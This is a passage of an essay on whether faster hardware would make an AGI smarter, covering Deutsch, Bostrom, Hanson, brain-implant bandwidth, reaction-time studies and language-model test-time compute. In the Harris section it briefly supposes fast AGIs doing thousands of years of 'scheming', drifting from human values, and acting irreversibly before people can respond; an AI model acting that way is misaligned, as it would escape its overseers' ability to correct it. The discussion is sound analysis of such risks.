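The claim that speed is not sufficient has plenty of support. A faster dog would still be a dog, and a faster researcher would still have to wait for the results of a trial. Deutsch also cites the long prehistoric period in which people improved almost nothing. He told Walker that physicists and computer scientists understood enough by the 1930s, 1940s or 1950s to invent the theory of quantum computers, but nobody thought of computation as a matter of physics until the 1980s. Deutsch blames bad philosophy and a scientific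 culture that favoured small steps over fundamental questions. If he is right, the delay had little to do with slow thinking or slow experiments. People who thought faster but had the same interests might just have produced more small steps.

None of these examples shows that speed makes no difference. By the formula, a speed-up is useless only if w is exactly one, which would mean that thinking takes up none of the time spent growing up. Even when w is 0.9, the child grows up almost two years sooner. A critical rationalist can hardly believe that w is one, because according to the post, minds have to think actively about everything they learn. The post also says that people judge theories by observation but "primarily" by all the other kinds of criticism. Those are mostly thinking, so on this account a large part of learning should go faster on faster hardware.

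The post's reason for denying this is that people don't use all of their brains' computing resources. If that is true, it is a good reason to think that more of the same resources wouldn't help, just as a cook who uses one ring of a cooker gains nothing from a fifth ring. But a speed-up in the strict sense makes every step happen sooner, including the steps the mind already uses. The cook would benefit if the one ring heated the soup in a thousandth of the time.

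The argument about ideas that block other ideas is better, but its strength depends on how people escape such ideas. Deutsch told Walker that if somebody gave him an unsolved problem in physics, he might come back after a year and say that he had solved it, that he hadn't, or that it was insoluble. If he would have solved it after a year of pure thought, he would solve it in under nine hours at a thousand times the speed. If he needed a colleague to point out his mistake, speed would still help, but he would have to wait for the colleague. If he was never going to notice the mistake, he would fail at any speed.

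A defender could argue that, by "direct", the post's author means only to deny that knowledge grows in proportion to speed. This reading is quite plausible. With a waiting share of 0.1, a thousandfold speed-up makes the child grow up about ten times sooner, not a thousand times. Elsewhere in the post, the author says only that AIs won't become smarter "primarily" through better hardware, which also allows hardware to play some part. But the author uses the stronger claim to answer people who expect AIs to become smarter much faster than we do, and a child who grows up ten times sooner does become smarter much faster.

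Slowing the child down makes the problem with the stronger claim even clearer. Vinge mentioned that running a mind on weak hardware would produce an artificial being that was "literally slow". If an AGI child ran a thousand times slower than a human and its waiting share were still 0.1, it would need more than 16,000 years to grow up. In practice it would do even worse, because people would seem to speak 150,000 words a minute and it couldn't follow them. The stronger claim, that hardware speed makes no difference to the creation of knowledge, wrongly implies that this child would be ready for university at 18.

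## Could people keep pace with a faster AGI?

Once an AGI has grown up, its speed gives it an advantage over the people around it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from two other kinds of mind that could far outperform ours. A collective superintelligence is a very large or very well organised group of smaller minds. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and much better, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees do.

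Deutsch rejects the idea of a quality superintelligence if "better" means able to understand things that people never could, but his theory doesn't rule out a collective one. Bostrom didn't think it mattered very much whether speed, collective or quality superintelligence came first, because any of them could eventually invent the technology for creating the others.

Bostrom wrote that speed alone would let a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

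A speed gap this large can matter as much as a difference in kind, because people usually need answers by a certain time. Suppose a contract contains a trap that a lawyer would find after a year of thought, but her client has to sign it tomorrow. She will be no more useful to him than a lawyer who could never find it. A lawyer who thought 10,000 times faster would find the trap in less than an hour.

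### Fast teenagers and fast workers

The writer Sam Harris (2016) put this worry to Deutsch in *Surviving the Cosmos*, an interview on his podcast. Deutsch had compared AGIs to wayward teenagers. Harris asked him to imagine teenagers who are no more intelligent than their parents but think a million times faster. In one week they could do 20,000 years of scheming, and their goals could move a long way from ours before anybody noticed. In a TED talk the same year, Harris applied the arithmetic to competition between developers, where a six-month lead would be worth 500,000 years.

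The economist Robin Hanson described a society of fast minds in *The Age of Em* (2016). His "ems" are emulations, computer models of particular human brains that are accurate enough to behave as the originals would. He assumed they would arrive before any other kind of AGI. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and managers tend to run faster than the workers they supervise. The economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans can't compete for jobs, so those who have investments live off them.

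For an em at that speed, a month lasts about 83 years, so an economy that seemed to ordinary humans to be growing explosively would seem to ems to grow rather slowly. Ems are copies of human minds, so the forecast doesn't depend on a new kind of thought. Yet people with biological brains play little part in running Hanson's world. His forecast rests on a long series of assumptions and may well be wrong, but Deutsch's premises about minds don't rule it out.

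### Deutsch's reply

Deutsch replies that whatever speeds up an AGI can speed up human thought too, as writing already has. Talking to Harris, he gave language as another example, because it lets several people work on the same problem. In the long run, he said, the technology that makes better computers will also make better brain implants.

He also argued that Harris's gap would have to open gradually. The teenagers will have done 5,000 years of thinking, and then 10,000, before they reach 20,000. At some point they will be only one year ahead, and they would like to take us with them. If they are five years ahead, we can adopt whichever of their ideas are better than ours and dispute the rest.

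At a million times human speed, however, the teenagers would be a year ahead after about 32 seconds and five years ahead in less than three minutes. Harris objected that all this could happen in minutes or hours. Deutsch answered that before there is technology to do it in minutes, there will be technology to do it over years. He called this "brain add-on technology" and said we could use it too.

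The reply assumes that AGIs speed up gradually and that brain add-ons keep up with them. If software is the limit, a gradual speed-up is less likely, because a hardware overhang would let the first AGI run very fast almost at once, leaving people no slow period in which to catch up. Deutsch also assumed, "to be generous", that the teenagers start out sharing our values. If they didn't, they might not want to take us along.

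Harris then asked what would happen if building a superhuman AI were easier than designing the implants. He added that we might even need such an AI to tell us how to connect our brains to it. Deutsch found this implausible, but said we would then face the same difference in values that 20,000 years of ordinary cultural change would have produced anyway. Harris pointed out that our descendants' values can't hurt us, whereas a fast AI could act on its values while we were still alive.

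Deutsch eventually agreed that no deep principle prevents people from building something disastrous. He thinks universality guarantees that people could in principle bridge any gap in understanding, but a good outcome is only "available to us if we play our cards right". For people to keep pace, somebody has to find a way to speed up human thought soon enough and make it available to nearly everyone.

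### Using a fast tool

Writing and computers let people finish many tasks sooner, but they don't make anyone's nerve cells work faster. Suppose a scientist's project takes 100 hours, of which 90 are calculation. A computer could reduce the calculation to almost nothing, but she would still need ten hours to choose the problem, interpret the results and notice her mistakes, and a faster computer would hardly shorten that. An AGI that thought a thousand times faster and had the same computer could do those ten hours of thinking in 36 seconds.

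She could ask an AI to do some of the remaining thinking, but she would still have to tell it what she wanted and find out what it had done. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for people who direct AI agents, estimates that a person can give an agent at most about 20 bits a second, roughly the rate of speech. The agent can send information back faster, for example in a diagram, but a better diagram wouldn't let her give instructions any faster.

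Reading the AI's thoughts would be slow too. If it thought in words, at 150 words per minute of its own time, then at a thousand times human speed it would produce 150,000 words in one of our minutes, which would take the scientist ten hours to read. In practice she would read a summary and have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it.

The history of writing supports only part of Deutsch's reply. Tools can make people much more capable, which helps a lot when the slow part of a task is remembering or calculating. But an AGI can use the same tools, and it would still do the rest of the thinking faster.

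### Ten bits a second

Perhaps people already think much faster than they can speak or type, and a direct connection to a computer would let them use that speed. Elon Musk has made this argument for Neuralink, his brain-implant company, saying that communicating with one's fingers is too slow.

The biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people have little untapped speed. They estimated that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second. An expert typist, for example, produces two words a second, or about ten characters, and each character of English carries only about one bit because a reader can often guess the next letter. Differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, since they don't change the text.

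Very different activities gave similar results.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing the computer game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |

Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving is the best evidence that slow fingers aren't the main problem. In one record attempt of 12.78 seconds, the player spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube and the rest solving it. If hand movement were the main limit, inspection should have taken a much smaller share of the time. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

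The exact figure depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a paper comparing animal communication with speech, cites estimates of about 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, measured the sounds of recorded English, not the message the speaker meant to convey. The rate was about 28 bits a second when a small language model predicted what came next, and about 25 with a much larger one, because sounds that the model can predict carry less information.

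Another criticism is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. When The New York Times (2024) reported the work, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the case for conscious tasks "airtight", but said the rate would be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as those that control walking. This matters for the brain as a whole, but Deutsch's argument depends on speeding up conscious thought. Even Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant company Paradromics, puts the bottleneck for cognitive tasks below 50 bits a second.

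A more serious problem is that the rate at which people act on their choices doesn't show how much thinking went into them. A chess player who takes ten minutes to choose one of 30 legal moves conveys about five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit a second, though she may have thought very hard. So the estimate doesn't measure the speed of thought in the sense that matters for an AGI, and it can't show that faster thought is impossible. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could bypass the limit, but he added that nobody really knows why it exists.

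The research suggests that a faster connection to the brain wouldn't be enough. Zheng and Meister point out that people seem to pursue one line of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. An implant that carried thoughts out of the brain faster would still be limited by how quickly people think.

### What implants can do

Brain–computer interfaces record signals from the brain and turn them into text or movement. So far, they mainly help people who can't speak or move. The table compares three of these systems with ordinary typing and speech. Zheng and Meister describe two of them, and researchers in San Francisco reported the third later in 2023. The table uses the same estimate of one bit per character.

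| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes intended speech | 62 words a minute | about 5 |
| San Francisco speech implant | 78 words a minute | about 6.5 |
| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speech at a comfortable pace | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Pointing is a different task, so its rates aren't strictly comparable, but the results are similar. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second, while its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Cheaper devices do far worse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, published in 2026, the Brainfingers device achieved less than 0.5 bits a second and the mouse about 5 or 6.

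These are impressive results for patients, and the speeds may well improve. But an implant that matched the speed of speech would let most people communicate no faster than they already can. To match an AGI running at a thousand times human speed, people would need something quite different.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains why adding electrodes is unlikely to let people keep pace with a faster AGI. More electrodes can record more signals, but a person still has to decide which signals express what they mean. A speech implant might detect a word that its user is reading silently or has decided not to say. Better prediction can reduce the number of choices the user has to make, so early improvements may be large, but after that the user's own decisions increasingly limit the speed. Jiang regards it as an open question whether there is a faster inner stream of thought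 that existing experiments miss.

Jiang also notes that mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, but many of their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. One possible reason is that muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals, so the brain has to send its commands on a similar schedule. If thinking depends on these rhythms, speeding it up a thousandfold would mean changing the timing of the whole brain.

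Deutsch's point that a device can replace any part of the brain doesn't remove this difficulty, because a fast device would still have to wait for signals from ordinary nerve cells. By Amdahl's law, a thousandfold speed-up would require the device to take over at least 99.9% of the steps that happen one after another, so engineers would have to replace nearly all the parts of the brain that limit the speed of thought.

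Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand either memory or speed. This doesn't conflict with what Deutsch had told Harris, which was that adding memory would be easy only in principle, because it breaks no law of physics.

People may not lack long-term storage. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits a second for a hundred years, without ever sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's connections could store at most about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. Both figures are rough, but they support Deutsch's remark that we don't run out of memory. Extra storage would probably do little for someone who couldn't fill it any faster, though a larger working memory might still help.

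### Copying the brain instead

If nobody can speed up a living brain much, people might still get fast minds by becoming Hanson's ems. Deutsch holds that a person is a running program, so he could accept an accurate emulation of somebody as that same person running on new hardware. His reply would then be fully true, because the person and the AGI could run on identical computers.

Brain emulation is a long way off. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for the field in 2008, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reviews progress since then in recording what the cells in a brain do, mapping how they connect, and simulating the result. By 2024, researchers had mapped the connections in the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many.

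A map of the connections isn't enough, either. Biologists published one for a roundworm with only 302 nerve cells in 1986, but decades later they still couldn't use it to reproduce everything the worm does. The map doesn't show how strongly each cell affects the others or how those effects change as the animal learns. Researchers make these maps by cutting a preserved brain into very thin slices, so a person would have to die before becoming an em this way.

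None of this shows that human emulation is impossible, and faster computers and better microscopes may bring it sooner. But somebody could build an AGI without solving any of these problems, because an AGI doesn't have to copy a particular person. Harris's worry that AGI might come before people can join it therefore seems reasonable. Emulation could come first, as Hanson supposed, but then the first very fast minds would be emulated people, and everyone else would still be slow.

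### What happens during the delay

A friendly AGI might help people catch up by designing implants very quickly. But somebody would still have to test the implants in humans, and the AGI couldn't speed up the trials.

People might also get the technology at very different times, so some could have the same hardware as AGIs while most did not. Writing, Deutsch's own example, is more than 5,000 years old, yet most adults in the world couldn't read until the twentieth century. Computers spread much faster, and brain implants might too, but surgery is harder to distribute than software. In Hanson's world, any em can in principle run at any speed, but running faster costs more, so the rich and the most productive can afford speeds that others can't.

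While the delay lasts, having the same potential as an AGI doesn't give people the same power. Similarly, the soldiers of an illiterate army may be as capable as those of a literate one, but they can't use a written map. Zheng and Meister imagine future roads designed for machines that process thousands of bits a second, and suggest that humans should keep off them, just as snails should keep off motorways. That would be good advice even if people and machines had exactly the same range of thought.

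Deutsch gives a good reason to think that people would not be like chickens beside a faster AGI. Nobody can teach a chicken to read, but the descendants of people who couldn't read have become physicists. On Deutsch's theory, the AGI would discover nothing that people could never understand. If they later gained its speed, they could learn what it had discovered. Even without that speed, they could understand many of the discoveries once the AGI had explained them.

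But a temporary advantage can have permanent effects. Deutsch himself told Harris that knowledge might need to be misused only once to end "the whole project of humanity". If an AGI, or a company that controlled one, did something irreversible in the first year, people's ability to understand and prevent such an act ten years later would not undo it.

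## What do differences between people show about speed?

Nobody has run a human mind at a thousand times its normal speed, but prehistory and psychology give us some indirect evidence about what speed does. People have had capable brains for a very long time and have achieved very different things with them, and living people differ somewhat in how fast they think.

### Capable brains that achieved little

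Deutsch's best evidence that software is the limit is the long prehistoric period in which almost nothing improved. He points out that our ancestors made clothes and campfires even before anatomically modern humans existed, so on his account of imitation they could already create explanations. Anyone who can create explanations should also innovate now and then, if only by accident, and each innovation makes others possible. Rapid progress should therefore have begun as soon as our ancestors had this ability. Since it didn't, he concludes that adults suppressed their children's creativity.

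He has no direct evidence of this suppression. He infers it from the lack of progress, so the argument is weaker if something else could have caused the delay.

Archaeologists disagree about how little early human technology and culture changed. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in 2000 that blades, pigments, bone tools and long-distance trade appeared gradually in Africa, at different times and places, and not in one late burst. Deutsch could accept this, since he claims only that progress was too slow for people to benefit from it within a lifetime. It is also uncertain whether early people had modern brains. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the braincase of *Homo sapiens* reached its present shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The shape of a skull is little guide to what a brain can compute, but the finding leaves open the possibility that the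 hardware changed.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a rival explanation in 2004. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and do better, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is

β(0.58 + ln N) − α,

where N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much the copies vary. If α is eight times β, for example, a group of more than about 1,700 people gets steadily better and a smaller group gets steadily worse, even though nobody discourages new ideas.

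Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand inhabitants stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Critics reply that the Tasmanians may have stopped because they no longer needed to, and that evidence from elsewhere linking population to technology is mixed.

If Henrich is right, having too few brains in contact with one another held people back. That is more like a shortage of processors than a fault in the program, although a small group loses software as a result. Deutsch's comparison of Athens with the rest of the ancient world shows that a large population isn't enough for rapid progress, but it doesn't rule out that a small one slows progress. Athens also exchanged goods and ideas with people all around the Mediterranean.

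On either explanation, a capable brain isn't enough for progress, but speed might still have helped. In Henrich's model, someone who could practise a skill ten times as often might copy it better, which would reduce α.

### Children get faster and reason better

In 1991 the psychologist Robert Kail pooled dozens of studies of how quickly children and adults respond. Across very different tasks, children of a given age were slower than adults by roughly the same factor. The factor was about three at age four or five and two at age eight, and approached one in the late teens. A computer with a slower clock would show the same pattern, so this is the closest thing in human life to a change in k. But a general difference in software, such as a poorer ability to concentrate, might also produce it.

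Astrid Fry and Sandra Hale tested 214 people aged 7 to 19 in 1996. Those who processed information faster tended to have larger working memories, and those with larger working memories tended to reason better. In their statistical model, the increase in speed accounted for nearly three-quarters of the improvement in working memory with age. Speed and working memory together accounted for nearly half of the improvement in reasoning.

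Many things change together as children grow, so height would also predict reasoning in a group aged 7 to 19. Fry and Hale controlled for age and still found that faster children had larger working memories. *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* (Mashburn, Barnett and Engle, 2023) recounts that J. A. Gilbert tested more than 1,100 children in 1894 and asked their teachers which were bright, average or dull. Within each age group, a simple reaction-time task separated the three categories better than any other test. The teachers may, however, have called some children bright because they answered quickly.

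Speed might plausibly improve reasoning. People lose what they are holding in working memory unless they keep refreshing it, and *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* describes the argument that thinking and refreshing compete for the same limited time. A faster child can therefore get through more of a problem before forgetting the first part.

But this mechanism wouldn't help an AGI on faster hardware, because a strict speed-up accelerates every step, including forgetting. At a thousand times the speed, a thought that used to fade after ten seconds would fade after a hundredth of a second, so the mind could do exactly as much with it as before. The child benefits only because thinking gets faster relative to forgetting. So even if speed is the whole cause of what Fry and Hale found, it doesn't follow that an AGI would reason better on faster hardware.

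### Are faster adults more intelligent?

Adults who respond faster tend to do somewhat better on intelligence tests. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* (Schubert, 2019) pooled 19 studies to compare people's fastest responses with their slowest. *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?* (Schubert, Löffler and colleagues, 2023) timed the brain's own responses by recording electrical activity from the scalp. The correlations between time and test score are negative because shorter times go with higher scores.

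| Measure of speed | Participants | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to a single signal | 53,542 for all measures in the review | −0.22 |
| Choosing among eight responses | as above | −0.40 |
| A person's fastest responses | 3,767 | −0.18 |
| A person's average responses | 3,767 | −0.28 |
| A person's slowest responses | 3,767 | −0.33 |
| Timing of brain responses | 148 | −0.49 to −0.78 |

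Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a correlation of −0.3 means they share about 9%. The figures for brain responses are higher partly because the researchers corrected them for measurement error. An earlier study of 134 people had found a correlation of −0.89, which Schubert and colleagues thought was probably an overestimate. The link may also depend on age. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, compared 2,196 Scots in groups aged about 30, 50 and 69.

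Mental speed could correlate with intelligence test scores without causing intelligence. According to *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, many studies in this field use intelligence tests with a time limit, so quick people might score higher just because they finish more questions.

A healthier or better-connected brain might also be both quicker and better at reasoning. Or the important difference could be in attention. Someone whose mind wanders will respond very slowly now and then, which could explain why people's slowest responses predict their ability best. Mashburn and colleagues favour attention, but they describe a 2002 study in which attention predicted reasoning and speed did not, and a 2019 study that found the reverse. The two teams measured attention differently, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as attention.

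The best test is to make people faster and see whether they become more intelligent. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues did this with nicotine absorbed through the skin (*Faster, but not smarter*, 2018). Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received nicotine and who a placebo. Nicotine made people respond faster in a memory task and made one of the brain's electrical responses occur earlier, but it had no clear effect on their intelligence scores.

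*Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, reports that the experiment had only 47 participants. If nicotine had no effect on the test scores, a difference as large as the one they measured would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Nicotine accounted for about 8% of the variation in reaction times and 5% in test scores, which are not very different. So the result is evidence against a large effect of speed but not against a modest one.

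Training studies also suggest that speed is not the main cause of differences in intelligence. In the ACTIVE trial, which Karlene Ball and colleagues reported in 2002, about 2,800 older Americans trained in speed, memory or reasoning, or received no training. Each trained group improved at the skill it had practised and hardly at all at the others. *Mechanisms of Training-Related Change in Processing Speed* does say that speed training has shown promising effects, including a later onset of dementia. A long-term study of Scots also counts against speed as the main cause. Ian Deary and colleagues reported in 2009 that people's intelligence scores at about 56 predicted how fast they were at 69, but their speed at 56 did not predict their later scores.

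Speed still has some value. In data on 1,176 young adults, *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* found that people with higher intelligence scores were faster on simple tests but made complex decisions more slowly. They may have used the extra time to think more, and a faster mind would finish that thinking sooner.

### Bigger brains and more nerve cells

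Brains differ as hardware in size as well as speed. Among people, brain volume correlates with intelligence at about 0.24, which corresponds to roughly 6% of the variation. More cells working at the same time could compute more each second, even if no single cell worked faster, and could also store more.

Comparisons between species show that brain size alone explains little. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts nerve cells by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. She and her colleagues found that an African elephant has about 257 billion nerve cells, three times as many as a person, but only 5.6 billion of them are in its cerebral cortex, compared with about 16 billion in ours. She thinks the number in the cortex matters most for human abilities. However, researchers using another method counted about 37 billion in the cortex of the long-finned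 pilot whale. If both counts are right, even a large number of nerve cells in the cortex isn't enough for human abilities, which is what Deutsch would expect.

### Can everyone learn quantum computing?

Deutsch's theory implies that anybody without serious brain damage can understand whatever the cleverest people understand. Patel tested this with the National Adult Literacy Survey. He said 21–24% of Americans were at its lowest level and so couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He argued that the theory fails if these people could never explain quantum computing.

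Deutsch replied that a few people have such severe brain damage that they would need new hardware, but that a problem affecting 24% of the population is "definitely" one of software. He compared these adults to people from another culture, who would need to learn many of our ideas as well as our language. His relatives who were forced to emigrate quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

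Patel overstated the survey's result. Irwin Kirsch and colleagues reported in 1993 that many adults at the lowest level could do simple tasks such as totalling an entry on a deposit slip. A quarter of the people at that level were immigrants who may have been just learning English. But Deutsch's argument from numbers also fails, because a common problem can still be physical. At least a quarter of Americans, for example, are short-sighted. The history of literacy is better evidence for his view, since most people's ancestors couldn't read, and their descendants learned without any change of hardware. That shows that illiteracy is usually a software problem, but it doesn't show that everyone could invent a quantum algorithm.

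Patel also asked why people who do badly on these tests would choose lower-paid jobs too. He suggested a simpler explanation, that they have less mental power. Deutsch answered that if our culture used Mandarin, Brett Hall would end up in low-level work and people would blame his brain. This is a good warning, but Hall wouldn't also be slower to press a button when a light came on. People with lower intelligence scores are slightly slower at this, which is hard to explain by culture alone. The effect is small, though, so Deutsch's explanation could still account for much of the difference in test scores and jobs.

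### Twins who grew up apart

Patel's best evidence was that identical twins raised in different families have IQs that correlate at about 0.8. This is at the high end of what researchers have found, but all the main studies show a strong resemblance.

Pinker told Walker that heritability is the share of the differences within a particular group of people that is associated with differences in their genes, so it makes no sense to ask how heritable one person's intelligence is. To estimate it, researchers study separated twins, compare identical twins with fraternal ones and adopted siblings with biological ones, and look for statistical links between traits and parts of the genome. Pinker said that heritability is always less than one but well above zero for nearly every measurable psychological trait. For intelligence, it tends to rise with age.

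He agreed with Deutsch that a heritable trait needn't come directly from the workings of the brain. Someone whose genes make reading easy may spend more time in libraries, and much of the effect may then come from the libraries. This could explain why heritability rises with age, because adults choose their surroundings more freely than children do. Deutsch said that genes might also act through appearance, because people treat good-looking children differently, or by making an activity more rewarding. He added that any differences genes and surroundings don't explain may be due to people's own creativity. Pinker pointed out that even identical twins who grow up together correlate at only about 0.5 on many traits, although he thought random differences in brain development could be one reason.

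Deutsch also suggested to Patel that the real cause of IQ differences might be how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, in some respect that nobody has identified. Twins would share whatever feature prompts this treatment. Patel found it odd that adoptive parents could respond so reliably to a feature that researchers had missed, but Deutsch said that parents notice a lot about their children unconsciously.

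Suppose treatment accounts for a share t of the variation in IQ, and the treatment that separated twins receive correlates at c. Treatment alone then makes their IQs correlate at t × c. Neither number can exceed one, so both must be at least 0.8 for the correlation to reach 0.8. Treatment during one year would have to outweigh everything else in a child's life, and two families who had never met would have to treat the twins almost identically. That is very hard to believe, and it is much more plausible that treatment accounts for only some of the resemblance.

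### What could settle the argument?

If appearance is important, unrelated people who look alike should resemble each other in other ways. The psychologist Nancy Segal tested this with pairs of look-alikes and found little similarity in personality. A similar study of intelligence would be a fair test of one version of Deutsch's reply. He could suggest another feature, but he would need to name it before anyone collected the data, because there will always be something researchers haven't measured.

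Even a perfect twin study wouldn't show whether differences between people were in hardware or software. Deutsch counts mental contents that come from the genes as software, and he told Patel that they aren't immutable. So he could accept that intelligence is highly heritable and still deny that the cause is hardware.

A long teaching experiment would give us more evidence about range. Teachers could pay adults who learn slowly to study a difficult subject for years, pay them well, and change the method whenever it failed. If these adults eventually understood what faster learners understood, the two groups would have differed in speed or starting knowledge. If many of them stopped at the same point whatever the teachers tried, that would count against Deutsch, provided the researchers had agreed beforehand how to measure effort. Otherwise he could say that the learners didn't want it enough,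 as he does about Hall and Mandarin.

None of the people in these studies differ in speed by anything like a factor of a thousand. Kail's young children were about three times slower than adults, and it takes more than six successive triplings to reach a thousand. Extrapolating from people to a mind a thousand times faster gives a meaningless number, because nobody knows whether the link between speed and intelligence continues beyond the narrow range in which people vary, or whether speed causes the differences in intelligence at all. For example, suppose that a typical difference between adults (one standard deviation) is 15% in speed, and that speed correlates with intelligence at 0.3. We would then predict that the faster mind's IQ is more than 200 points higher. If that mind ran the same program, it would finish an hour's work in under four seconds, but its score on a test without a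 time limit wouldn't change.

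## What do current AI systems show about speed and learning?

Researchers can give an AI system a thousand times as much computation and see what changes, which nobody can do with a person. How much we can learn from the results about AGI in Deutsch's sense depends on what these systems are, and Deutsch denies that they are AGIs, or creative at all. He said in the conversation with Walker that ChatGPT wasn't creative. Pinker disagreed, citing a poem about electrons on Deutsch's website. Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

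Others see today's systems as early and uneven AGIs. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. If Deutsch is right, the models are only tools, and a creative mind might gain much more or much less from speed than these models do. But they are programs that learn and solve problems, so they can show what speed does for at least some such programs.

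### More speed or more thinking

A trained language model is a fixed program. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Its makers normally don't change the weights after that.

Suppose a model spends ten minutes on a problem, and its owner installs hardware that is 1,000 times faster. She can now get the same answer in 0.6 seconds. She could instead still wait ten minutes and have the model do what used to be a week's thinking, or make 1,000 separate attempts. Only the first option is a speed-up in the strict sense. The other two use the extra speed for more test-time compute, the calculation a trained system does when asked to solve a problem.

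According to thezvi, Anthropic already lets customers run Fable 5.2 two and a half times faster for double the price. Customers get only what they could have had by waiting, so the company presumably expects some of them to pay to avoid the wait.

Longer thinking often gives better answers, up to a point. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model keep thinking by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%. The score levelled off after about six extensions, and too many could make the model repeat itself in loops. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on puzzles, describes this levelling off as typical.

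Thinking longer can even make answers worse. Aryo Gema and colleagues reported in July 2025 that some models became more distracted by irrelevant details the longer they reasoned. One question asked how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and included an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple. The answer is two, but a model that keeps reasoning may work the probability into its answer and get it wrong.

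If a system attempts a task k times and each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | almost certain |
| 1% | 63% | almost certain |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a model repeated attempts at fixing a set of real software faults. It repaired 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. Each program's own tests showed which repairs worked.

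The results were different for mathematics problems without an automatic checker. When a small model made 10,000 attempts at each problem, it found at least one right answer for about 98% of them. But choosing the most common answer would have been right only about 41% of the time, hardly better than after 100 attempts. A follower of Popper could have predicted this, because faster hardware produced plenty of guesses but the system had no good way to criticise them.

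The last row of the table matters most for the range claim. If a program has no chance of finding an idea, speed won't help, as with Vinge's dog. But we can't tell whether the chance is zero by running the program, because a thousand failures are almost as likely when p is one in a million as when p is zero.

### Does training add abilities or only make them easier to reach?

This difficulty is behind a dispute about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding right answers. Developers have used it since 2024 to make models that reason at length before they answer. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared such models with the original models, before reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds of attempts.

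Yue and colleagues concluded that training with rewards had mostly taught the models to choose reliably among solutions they could already produce, and had made them less likely to try unusual ones. Models that learned from a stronger model's worked answers did gain new abilities. These findings would fit Deutsch's low opinion of rewards.

One reply was that the untrained models often got the right answer by accident. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted a success only when both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and found that the trained models did better however many attempts were allowed. Their result depends on how well another language model judged the reasoning. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia thought earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of problem, and it solved some puzzles that the original model had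 failed on every attempt.

In the cleanest experiment, Lifan Yuan and colleagues made up rules for altering strings of letters, so the rules couldn't have been in the model's earlier training data. They taught the model the rules one at a time, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. Afterwards, it could apply more than two in a row. When they instead trained it to copy worked examples of these pairs, it didn't learn to do this.

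So Yue's result seems to describe certain training runs, not reinforcement learning in general. Deutsch could call a longer chain of known rules a remix. But being able to combine two ideas for the first time is a real gain, and it came from practice, which faster hardware speeds up.

### How people and machines use a long day

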